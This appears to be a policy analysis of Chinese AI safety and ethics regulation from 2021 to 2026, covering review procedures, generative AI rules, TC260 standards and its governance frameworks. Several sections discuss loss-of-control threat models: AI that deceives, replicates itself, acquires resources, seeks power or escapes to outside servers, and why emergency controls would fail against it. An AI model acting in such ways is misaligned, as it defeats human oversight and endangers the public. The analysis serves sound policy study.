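The science ministry and nine other departments issued the implementing rules on October 8, 2023, according to Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Redefining AI Research Ethical Boundaries* (2023). The rules apply to research on people, including their biological samples and personal data, and to research on animals. They also apply to other research that may raise ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Much AI research falls under this last provision, which appears in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*.

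It is unclear whether every AI developer needs an ethics committee. In CSET's English version of the 2022 opinions, the duty covers organisations that work on AI "or" do ethically sensitive research. The Chinese sentence, which the 2023 measures repeat, covers only organisations that both work in a field such as AI and do research that touches on sensitive areas. A company that uses AI to sort parcels could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a committee, but a company that trains large general-purpose models would find that hard to argue.

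The 2026 measures for AI keep the same basic procedure. With the time limits from Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a newsletter's translation of them, an AI project goes through these steps:

1. The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee. The application covers the algorithms, data, funding, testing methods and intended users, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. An organisation without a suitable committee uses an outside review centre.

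2. The committee decides how closely to look. A normal review takes a meeting of at least five members, with experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish within 72 hours.

3. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, sends it back for changes or rejects it. It can extend the deadline for complex cases, and applicants can appeal.

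4. If the project is on the government's high-risk list, the organisation must then apply for a second review. The local or national authority in charge appoints a panel of outside experts, who check whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and makes sense. They have another 30 days, and the committee makes its final decision on the basis of their advice.

5. The committee checks approved projects again, generally at least once a year, or every six months for those on the high-risk list. It can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

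Highly autonomous systems are on the 2023 high-risk list, which also includes genetic engineering of human reproductive cells, invasive brain implants and two other kinds of AI work. The 2026 wording describes the three kinds of AI work as human-machine systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and steer social attitudes; and "highly autonomous automated decision-making systems" for situations with risks to safety or health. The ministry's April 2023 draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*, already covered highly autonomous systems.

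The last category is defined by where a system will be used, not by how capable it is, although its wording suggests a concern with loss of control. Software that drives a lorry or runs a chemical plant would qualify. A frontier model that can write its successor's training code would qualify only if its developers intend it for a dangerous setting. The experts on the second panel also start from the committee's opinion, and the AI measures do not require them to test the model themselves.

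### The AI version, 2026

The industry ministry and nine other departments issued the AI measures on March 20, 2026, and announced them on April 3. They took effect at once. Under the measures, organisations "shall" set up committees and apply for reviews, so these duties are mandatory, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline".

The measures have modest legal rank. The Chinese text is numbered as an ordinary ministry document, not as a ministerial order, the form departments use to issue formal rules. Ordinary documents cannot create new penalties, which is probably why the article on violations refers investigators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. A developer who skipped a review would break the measures but could be punished only under a suitable provision elsewhere.

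The review criteria come closest to addressing loss of control under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness. Committees must check whether a system can withstand open environments, extreme situations and interference. They must also check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. These are sensible questions to ask the developer of an autonomous agent, and a committee with the right expertise could use them to ask about deception or self-copying. But because the measures set no tests or thresholds, a committee could also accept minimal safeguards, such as a stop button and a phone number.

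The final measures are weaker than the August 2025 draft on one point that matters for catastrophic risk. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the draft required applicants to assess the risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology. The final text requires them to assess only the risks from its expected application. Developers can therefore leave out the risk that a model could help terrorists, which is a form of misuse and one of the main dangers that worry experts on frontier AI. The measures still list "reasonably controlling risks" among their general principles. The final text is stricter than the draft in other ways. It requires applicants to submit an emergency plan and bars a review centre from carrying out both the original and the second review of the same project.

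Article 26 limits how far the second review applies to the best-known AI models. A project can skip that review if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, as long as that process covers ethics. A public chatbot that can sway opinion would probably be on the high-risk list, but it must also go through the CAC's filing process, so its developer may not need a review by outside experts. The industry ministry's April 2026 explanation presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. However, the CAC's checks grew out of content control, and Ng found in 2024 that they had no concrete tests for dangers such as self-replication or help with biological weapons.

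The ethics measures cover research and development inside China even if it never leads to a product, while the filing rules cover only services for the public. If a company trained a powerful model solely for its own engineers, ethics review might be the only one of these procedures that applied. Many specialists worry about this case because a laboratory could use such a model to speed up AI research long before outsiders knew of it. However, the company's own committee would conduct the review. The measures require organisations to protect the committee's independence, but the company still pays for its staff and offices.

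Geopolitechs compares the result to the regulation of medicines because projects need approval in advance and monitoring afterwards. The analogy goes too far, since most AI developers in China have to convince their own committee, whereas a drug company has to convince an outside regulator with trial data. The measures also do not specify what evidence is enough.

It is too early to know how strict the committees will be. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the programme. The ministry's explanation of the measures cites discrimination and deepfakes. If officials train reviewers on those examples, reviewers will presumably look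 for those problems first.

TC260 updated its ethics advice in the same month. Its new guidelines have nine principles, one of which is that "control remains with humans" (SESEC, *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026), and human control is also among the minimum requirements. The April draft had listed the weakening of human control among its main risks (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*, 2026). Service providers should have ways to intervene in an emergency and let people opt out, much as in the 2021 norms. The guidelines create no new rules (SESEC, *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, 2026).

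### What became of the long-term clauses

The best reason to take Chinese ethics norms seriously is that some of them later become obligations. Freshfields made this argument in January 2021, when TC260's first AI guide was new. TC260 had introduced a voluntary specification on personal information in 2017. By October 2020 it formed the basis of a draft personal information law, which the legislature passed the following year. The firm thought it would not be "overly surprising" if the AI guide also became the basis of a law.

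The 2026 measures list seven ethical principles. Five come from the Party and State Council opinions of 2022: human well-being, the right to life, fairness, risk control and openness. The other two, on privacy and on keeping AI "controllable and trustworthy", match principles in the Ethical Norms of 2021. The norms also include a right to halt a system, which has a rough counterpart in the measures' criterion that users must be able to intervene. Review committees must therefore check for human control, which regulators could not enforce in 2021.

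The review rules did not carry over the principles' clauses about the long term. The Beijing Principles mention "superintelligence" and "AGI", but none of the review rules do. The Governance Principles called for research on "increasingly advanced AI", but no later ethics text made anyone responsible for doing it or acting on the results. A review committee in 2026 has to consider whether a project discriminates and whether its logs are complete, but not whether it brings machines closer to escaping human control.

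The comparison with personal data is also limited because superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone. By 2020, data leaks and fraud were hurting large numbers of people, so the legislature, which had a draft to copy, also had victims to answer to. The period for officials to study AI ethics legislation ended in 2025 without a general AI law, although the new article in the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI ethics.

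The industry and science ministries could strengthen the review system without going to the legislature, because they can change the high-risk list when they see a need. If they added AI systems that improve themselves, or models above a certain level of capability, developers would need a second review of those systems by outside experts. Ng has made a similar point about the CAC's filing process, to which regulators could add questions about biological weapons. For now, the three AI entries on the list are substantively the same as in 2023.

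## Generative AI rules, the Bletchley summit and the first safety framework, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than eight months later China issued binding rules for similar services. These rules mainly control what chatbots tell the public. Over the following year or so, Chinese diplomatic statements, a Party resolution and technical documents also addressed AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make weapons, but none gave developers a specific, enforceable duty to prevent these things.

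### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023. On July 10, the CAC and six other bodies, including the science, industry and police ministries, issued the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023), which took effect on August 15. In a law firm's commentary, *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Mark (2023) found the final version more supportive of the technology than the draft. The measures encourage home-grown chips and algorithms, shared computing power and larger public datasets, and they promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

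The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Measures don't mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They clearly cover a company that hosts such a model as a chatbot, but it is less clear whether they cover a company that only publishes the parameters.

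Article 4 requires providers to prevent content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, avoid harming people's health, reputation or privacy, and make their services more transparent and accurate. Other articles require lawful sources of training data, consent for the use of personal information, and steps to keep children from becoming addicted. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang conclude that the Measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

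The Measures could apply indirectly to catastrophic misuse. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activities must respond, for instance by restricting or cutting off the service, keep records and report to the authorities. This would cover a terrorist seeking help with a nerve agent, but only once the provider noticed. No article requires anyone to test in advance whether a model could give such help, or deals with AI that acts against its operators' wishes.

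Penalties come mostly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. The CAC can also have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

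### Security assessment and filing

Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The requirement depends on the service's potential influence over the public, which makes sense because the CAC first created the filing system for recommendation algorithms. A model's skill at chemistry or hacking does not affect whether its provider must file.

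The Measures do not specify what the assessment should contain. TC260 did so in a technical document numbered TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released on February 29, 2024. According to SESEC, it set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The provider, or an outside agency that it hires, goes through these steps:

1. It prepares the test materials. These are a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One of the smaller banks has questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the other has questions that it should not refuse.

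2. It checks the training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. Software examines at least a tenth of all the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.

3. It puts at least 1,000 questions from the main bank to the model. People, keyword filters and classification models (programs trained to recognise forbidden content) check the answers. By each of these methods, at least 90 percent must be free of the listed risks.

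4. It tests refusals with at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first and at most 5 percent in the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid every political subject.

5. It marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence and submits the report with its filing. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign.

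Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "core socialist values" and nine are kinds of discrimination. Another five concern commercial misconduct, seven concern individual rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An assessor could count instructions for making a pathogen as a failure, since they might endanger someone's health or break another law, but the question bank doesn't have to include any questions about making weapons.

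The pass mark is also poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, because a model can give forbidden answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or false rumours, but one working recipe for a pathogen could cause a disaster.

The rules are also weak on upgrades, which can give a model dangerous abilities that the old version lacked. A draft of TC260-003 from October 2023 would have required providers to file again after important updates. The final text requires them only to have a mechanism for new in-house assessments, although Article 17 of the Measures still covers changes to a filing.

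### A sentence on long-term risks

One sentence in TC260-003's general provisions goes well beyond content control. It states that providers "shall pay close attention" to the possible long-term risks of generative AI. They must be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself and modify itself, and must focus on the danger that generative AI could help people write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

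Providers don't have to assess themselves against this sentence, although it appears mandatory because the document uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The self-assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in Chapter 4. A company could therefore submit a complete report without mentioning deception or weapons, which fits Ng's finding that the filing process had no concrete tests for such dangers. The required "caution" is also undefined, so companies might interpret it as anything from testing every new model for self-replication to circulating a memo.

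TC260's October draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), did not contain the sentence, so the drafters must have added it between October 11, 2023 and the end of February 2024. In the same period they narrowed the assessment, which under the draft had to cover every provision in the document. This change was probably routine, since the draft's general provisions held little that anyone could test, but it meant that companies did not have to report on the chapter containing the new warning.

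TC260 then turned the document into a national standard. The first version, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, came out on May 17 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). It was open for public comment until July 22, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The draft kept the 31 risks and the main pass marks but dropped the sentence on long-term risks, which had been published less than three months earlier. The chapter that had contained it became an overview of problems generative AI services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information.

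The final standard, the two agencies' *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), did not restore the sentence. CSET's translation does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI that deceives people, replicates itself or modifies itself. The standard did add rules for models that run on a user's own device and a requirement that developers regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

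| Date | Version | Sentence on long-term risks |
|---|---|---|
| October 11, 2023 | Draft of TC260-003 | Absent |
| February 29, 2024 | Final TC260-003 | Present, but outside the required assessment |
| May 17, 2024 | Draft national standard | Absent |
| April 25, 2025 (in force since November 1, 2025) | National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Absent |

None of these versions includes a reason for the deletion. TC260 had to follow formal drafting rules for the national standard, and may have cut the sentence because no inspector could check it. It may also have wanted to cover the subject elsewhere, since it published a separate framework on similar dangers that September. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that the committee had stopped worrying about them. But it removed the warning from a document that companies needed for market entry, and the framework has no such role.

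### The Global AI Governance Initiative

In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented principles to the Security Council that prioritized safety and human control, according to a summary of his remarks (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). On October 18, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*). In a letter dated October 23, China asked the United Nations to circulate the initiative's text as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Global AI Governance Initiative*).

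The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns of "unpredictable risks" and says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". It calls for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It also calls on organisations that research and develop AI to make it more explainable and predictable, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It urges governments to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and asks countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about military AI.

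Human control was already a principle in the 2021 ethics norms and in China's earlier position papers at the UN. The Initiative gave the principle more political weight, because Xi launched it himself, but did not make it more precise. The text does not explain how people might lose control of AI or how bad the result could be, and it sets no capability level at which stricter rules should apply.

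Much of the Initiative concerns access to technology. China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", presumably referring mainly to American export controls on advanced chips. It supports discussions at the UN about a new international institution to govern AI, with a greater say for developing countries.

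The Initiative also calls for making AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. This conflicts to some extent with its call to keep AI from terrorists, because developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. The conflict was small while open models added little to what a terrorist could learn from a textbook, but it grows as the models improve. The Initiative offers no way to decide when a model has become too dangerous to share.

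### China at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after Xi's speech, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China took part and signed the declaration published on the opening day, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session and referred to Xi's Initiative, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Reuters quoted him as saying countries have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale". Xinhua, the state news agency, also highlighted the delegation's call for a greater role for developing countries in its report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

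The declaration is much stronger than the Initiative on the risks of the most capable models. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models (UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). They identified substantial risks from intentional misuse and from unintended problems of control when AI does not match human intent. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing and evaluation.

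The declaration does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it creates no duties. The signatories resolved to cooperate on research and policy and encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Each country could choose its own rules "based on national circumstances".

In November 2023 the Chinese government was willing to sign a joint statement that AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. This is weaker evidence of its views than a document it wrote itself, because negotiators accept wording they would not have chosen. China also had its own reason to attend the summit, since it wanted a say in any international rules. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) presented the statement as an agreement to manage the risk collectively.

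The summit may also have influenced domestic standards. TC260's sentence on long-term risks appeared within four months and covers the same two broad dangers, misuse and AI that escapes control. However, this evidence is only circumstantial, and Chinese researchers had written about self-improving AI well before the summit.

### The Third Plenum, July 2024

The Party's Central Committee took up AI safety at its third plenum, held from July 15 to 18, 2024, two months after Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The plenum ended by adopting a broad reform programme, the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). The Party published it three days later, according to CGTN's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024).

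The resolution contains about 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029. It mentions AI in four places, as Bit Wise notes in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Two of these mentions treat AI as a strategic industry and as a subject for international cooperation. A third, in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion, calls for better "developing and managing" of generative AI. The fourth calls for oversight systems to ensure that AI is *anquan*.

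That call takes up only the second half of a sentence, after a pledge to strengthen the cybersecurity system (加强网络安全体制建设). It is a pledge to establish an oversight system for AI *anquan* (建立人工智能安全监管制度). Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the latter as an "AI security supervision system", whereas the English translation that Bit Wise quotes uses "safety".

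The link with cybersecurity somewhat weakens Sheehan's reading of *anquan* here as protection from large-scale threats, because the Central Committee could also have meant protection from hacking and data theft. But Sheehan is probably right that the call is about more than the political content of chatbots' answers, since the resolution deals with generative AI separately.

In a thread quoted by Bit Wise, Sheehan called the wording the "clearest indication" yet that concern about AI safety had reached the Party's top leaders, and thought they intended to act on it. The resolution does show that the subject was important enough to include in a national reform programme, but it does not specify which dangers the new system should cover, which agency should run it or what developers would have to do. Bit Wise describes the resolution as a whole as aspirational and abstract, so these gaps are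 not specific to AI.

### Framework 1.0: risks and countermeasures

TC260 published the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on September 9, 2024, less than eight weeks after the plenum. The framework is not binding and, according to its introduction, implements Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. It sets out risks, technical countermeasures and wider governance measures, followed by guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public.

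TC260's principles reflect competing aims, to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and to make preventing risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 listed 26 risks, half inherent in the technology and half arising from its use.

| Source of risk | Risks | Main technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Unexplainable decisions, bias, unreliable performance, theft or tampering, false output, attacks with misleading inputs | Better explanations; secure development standards |
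| Data | Illegal collection, harmful or poisoned content, poor annotation, leaks | Careful selection of training data; protection of personal information |
| AI systems | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, supply chain disruption | Disclosure of capabilities and risks; repair of flaws; supply chain checks |
| Use in cyberspace | Harmful content, unlabelled fakes, leaks by careless staff, cyberattacks, flaws passed on from one model to another | Protection against tampering; safeguards for sensitive output |
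| Use in the real world | Accidents and disruption in sectors such as energy and transport, crime, help with weapons | Limits on what a service can do; tracing its end use |
| Effects on thinking | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare | Detection of false output; limits on profiling users |
| Ethics | Discrimination and inequality, upheaval in the social order, AI becoming uncontrollable | Filtering data and checking output for discrimination; emergency controls in key sectors |

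The framework uses *anquan* in a broad sense. One of its 26 risks is that foreign governments might use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. Many English-speaking specialists would call this a trade or industrial policy problem, but the framework gives it the same formal standing as the risk that AI might try to take control from humanity.

TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, acquire and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that AI could design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets.

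TC260 recommended three precautions against this danger. Developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets. Services should stay within a preset scope and lack features that people might abuse. Customers' use of an AI system should also be traceable, to prevent them from using it to make weapons of mass destruction. TC260 did not suggest testing whether a model had acquired dangerous knowledge anyway, for instance by combining harmless facts from ordinary scientific papers. Still, developers could act on all three recommendations, unlike the instruction in TC260-003 to "focus on" the problem.

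### Framework 1.0 on losing control

The last of the 26 risks is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future. In this scenario, AI acquires external resources on its own, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries "to seize control from humans". This is far more specific than TC260's 2021 definition of loss of control. If such an attempt succeeded permanently, it would be an existential catastrophe, but the framework does not discuss that outcome.

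The one-sentence scenario does not explain why an AI would seek power or how it would get past the people running it. It also omits deception, which was in TC260-003, even though an AI that hid its intentions would be much harder to stop. The scenario may not need self-awareness. Computer viruses copy themselves without any inner life, and an AI could gather money and computing power simply because they help it complete a task.

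TC260 ended the framework with a table that matches every risk to countermeasures. For loss of control, the table lists only one technical measure, which is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". Key sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. The table lists the same measure for upheaval in the social order.

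Emergency controls would be useful if an AI that ran a power grid began to malfunction. They would do little about an AI that copied itself from a company's research servers to rented computers abroad, because the servers and the rented computers might both be outside the key sectors. Emergency measures also start after something has gone wrong, and in TC260's scenario the AI is trying to take control from the people who would have to carry them out.

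Some of the wider governance measures could help more, especially a proposal to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. These systems would need safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. The proposal would cover models based on what they can do, whereas the Interim Measures depend on who can use them. It might also apply before a model's public launch. But TC260 did not set the threshold, say who would run the register or explain what protection a very capable model would need.

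TC260 also proposed research on explaining AI decisions, a system for sharing information about threats, and emergency plans and drills. These might help people notice or contain an AI that was getting out of control, but in the closing table TC260 matched them to other risks, such as unexplainable decisions and software backdoors.

None of the ten guidelines for developers mentions the scenario, but several are relevant to it. Under these, developers should hold ethics reviews, secure the training environment and run regular safety tests, using tools such as sandboxes (isolated environments for trying out software). They should also find reliable "alignment algorithms" to keep risks to values and ethics controllable, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. A company could use a sandbox to test whether its model tries to copy itself or acquire resources, but TC260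 did not ask for that test. It also did not ask developers to stop training, withhold a model or alert the government if they saw such behaviour.

The clearest instruction to keep AI under human control is in the guidelines for users in key sectors, who should supervise what AI does, make sure it operates with human authorisation, and be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A hospital or a railway can do this for the software it buys, but it can't inspect how a developer trained a frontier model or what the model did in the laboratory. The Bletchley signatories had placed a particularly strong responsibility on the developers of the most powerful systems. Ten months later, TC260 gave those developers no specific task to address the worst scenario it described. Preventing loss of control became a stated principle only in Framework 2.0, published in September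 2025.

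## 2025: preventing loss of control becomes a stated principle

Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The framework is voluntary, but no earlier edition had done this. Since January, senior leaders had spoken about AI safety at home and abroad, and the government had added AI to its emergency planning. That autumn, however, a new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law gave companies no new duties, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked loss of control below data leaks from chatbots.

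### Signals from the leadership

On January 21, 2025, Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needs safety as a car needs brakes, because drivers can't accelerate with confidence unless they control the brakes. Ding is one of the Party's seven top leaders and heads the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), he was rejecting the view that development and safety conflict. Even an official who cares only about growth can accept his argument, because it makes safety a condition for going faster. The argument is less useful for deciding whether some systems are too dangerous to build.

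He also called unchecked competition between countries, rather than AI itself, a "gray rhino", a term for a highly probable but neglected danger. He promised that China would not compete recklessly and wanted the United Nations to play a central role, as it had with nuclear and biological dangers. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that in finance, government action has tended to accompany the label. But he was speaking to a foreign audience, and the remark also suited China's long-standing complaints about American export controls.

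The next signals were domestic. On February 25, the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, the first since 2005, which lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China, where Xi described AI safety as part of national security. The session placed it under public security, with disaster prevention, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety. The Third Plenum resolution had also grouped AI with similar risks, and the repetition supports Sheehan's view that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. However, neither text specifies what officials should monitor, and an AI system slipping out of control is much harder to recognise than an epidemic.

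On April 25, the Politburo devoted a study session to AI. These sessions are regular two-hour meetings on topics that the general secretary considers a priority. ChinaTalk counts Xi's closing remarks among his "precious few" direct statements on AI. According to the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted China to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up science. He also called for new laws and regulations and for monitoring of technology risks, and said AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

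Analysts disagreed about how much was new. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was struck by how closely the official account followed earlier Party messaging. The account does not mention generative AI, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* also calls the wording generic, but takes the session as a strong signal that the leadership was paying more attention to both AI development and safety. These readings are compatible. Xi's choice of subject is good evidence of his interest in AI, but the official account gives little idea of which dangers worried him.

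The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the large models behind chatbots. In July, though, he gave a speech in Shanghai on AI systems that can understand goals and make plans. On a slide about safety and governance, he raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors. He argued that AI already shows some capacity for this. Once it controls its own training, he said, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage while weakening human oversight. Zheng had not spoken publicly about such dangers before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), so it is unclear whether he raised them with the Politburo in April.

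### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley Park. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is more accurate, because the Association links existing institutions rather than being a new agency.

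Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced the network's origins through dozens of interviews in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The Third Plenum called for AI oversight a month later, and some took this as a sign that the leadership might support one. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, showed the United Nations a slide with the network's future name. Nothing official followed until the Paris summit. By choosing a network, the government avoided having to select one of the competing groups.

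Three people at Tsinghua University did much of the work. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, is the most outspoken about extreme risk. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that issued the 2021 ethics norms, advises the State Council. He and Yao helped write an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has long led talks on AI with American think tanks. She isn't listed on the Association's website, but she wrote a newspaper article about its launch.

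The Association has no laboratory or testing programme of its own, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The British and American institutes are government bodies that test companies' models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities and do their own research. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the Association would do such work in China. Some members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests look for problems ranging from politically unwelcome output to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

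The Association's links to the state were also vague at first. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, said its founders had set it up "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the Association mainly to have a voice in international discussions. If so, it could lose that role to the world AI cooperation organisation that China also proposed in July 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new body would replace the Association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

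Yao, Xue and Zeng had all warned about catastrophic or existential risk before 2025. For now, the Association matters mostly because it lets them give these warnings on behalf of something that resembles a national institute. It has not given them any power over Chinese developers.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Shanghai's annual AI event, on July 26, 2025. He said that humans should always control AI. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation, including several on safety:

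- risk assessments, targeted measures against the risks found, and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would recognise
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research on safety and on how AI systems reach their decisions
- ways to trace AI systems, to prevent misuse
- a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source AI

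These proposals are more practical than the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. The Initiative promoted open-source AI but offered no way to judge when a model is too dangerous to share. Safety guidelines for open-source communities could provide one, depending on their content.

It would be valuable for countries to recognize each other's safety tests, because a developer could then show a foreign government that its model had passed a serious one. But countries would first have to agree on what to test. In November, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that their methods overlap but they test for different things. Foreign evaluators concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators check mainly for compliance with domestic law, policy and values (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

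The Action Plan came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, even though the premier attended. Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out.

### Framework 2.0 and its new principle

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on September 15 with CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre. The CAC guided the work, and contributors included universities, research institutes, Alibaba and Huawei. According to the preface, a new edition was necessary after only a year because progress had been "beyond expectation". Its examples are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable open models that are cheap to run.

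The new principle combines trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. It calls for a control system at "critical stages" so that people "retain the final decision-making authority", and for aligning AI with human values.

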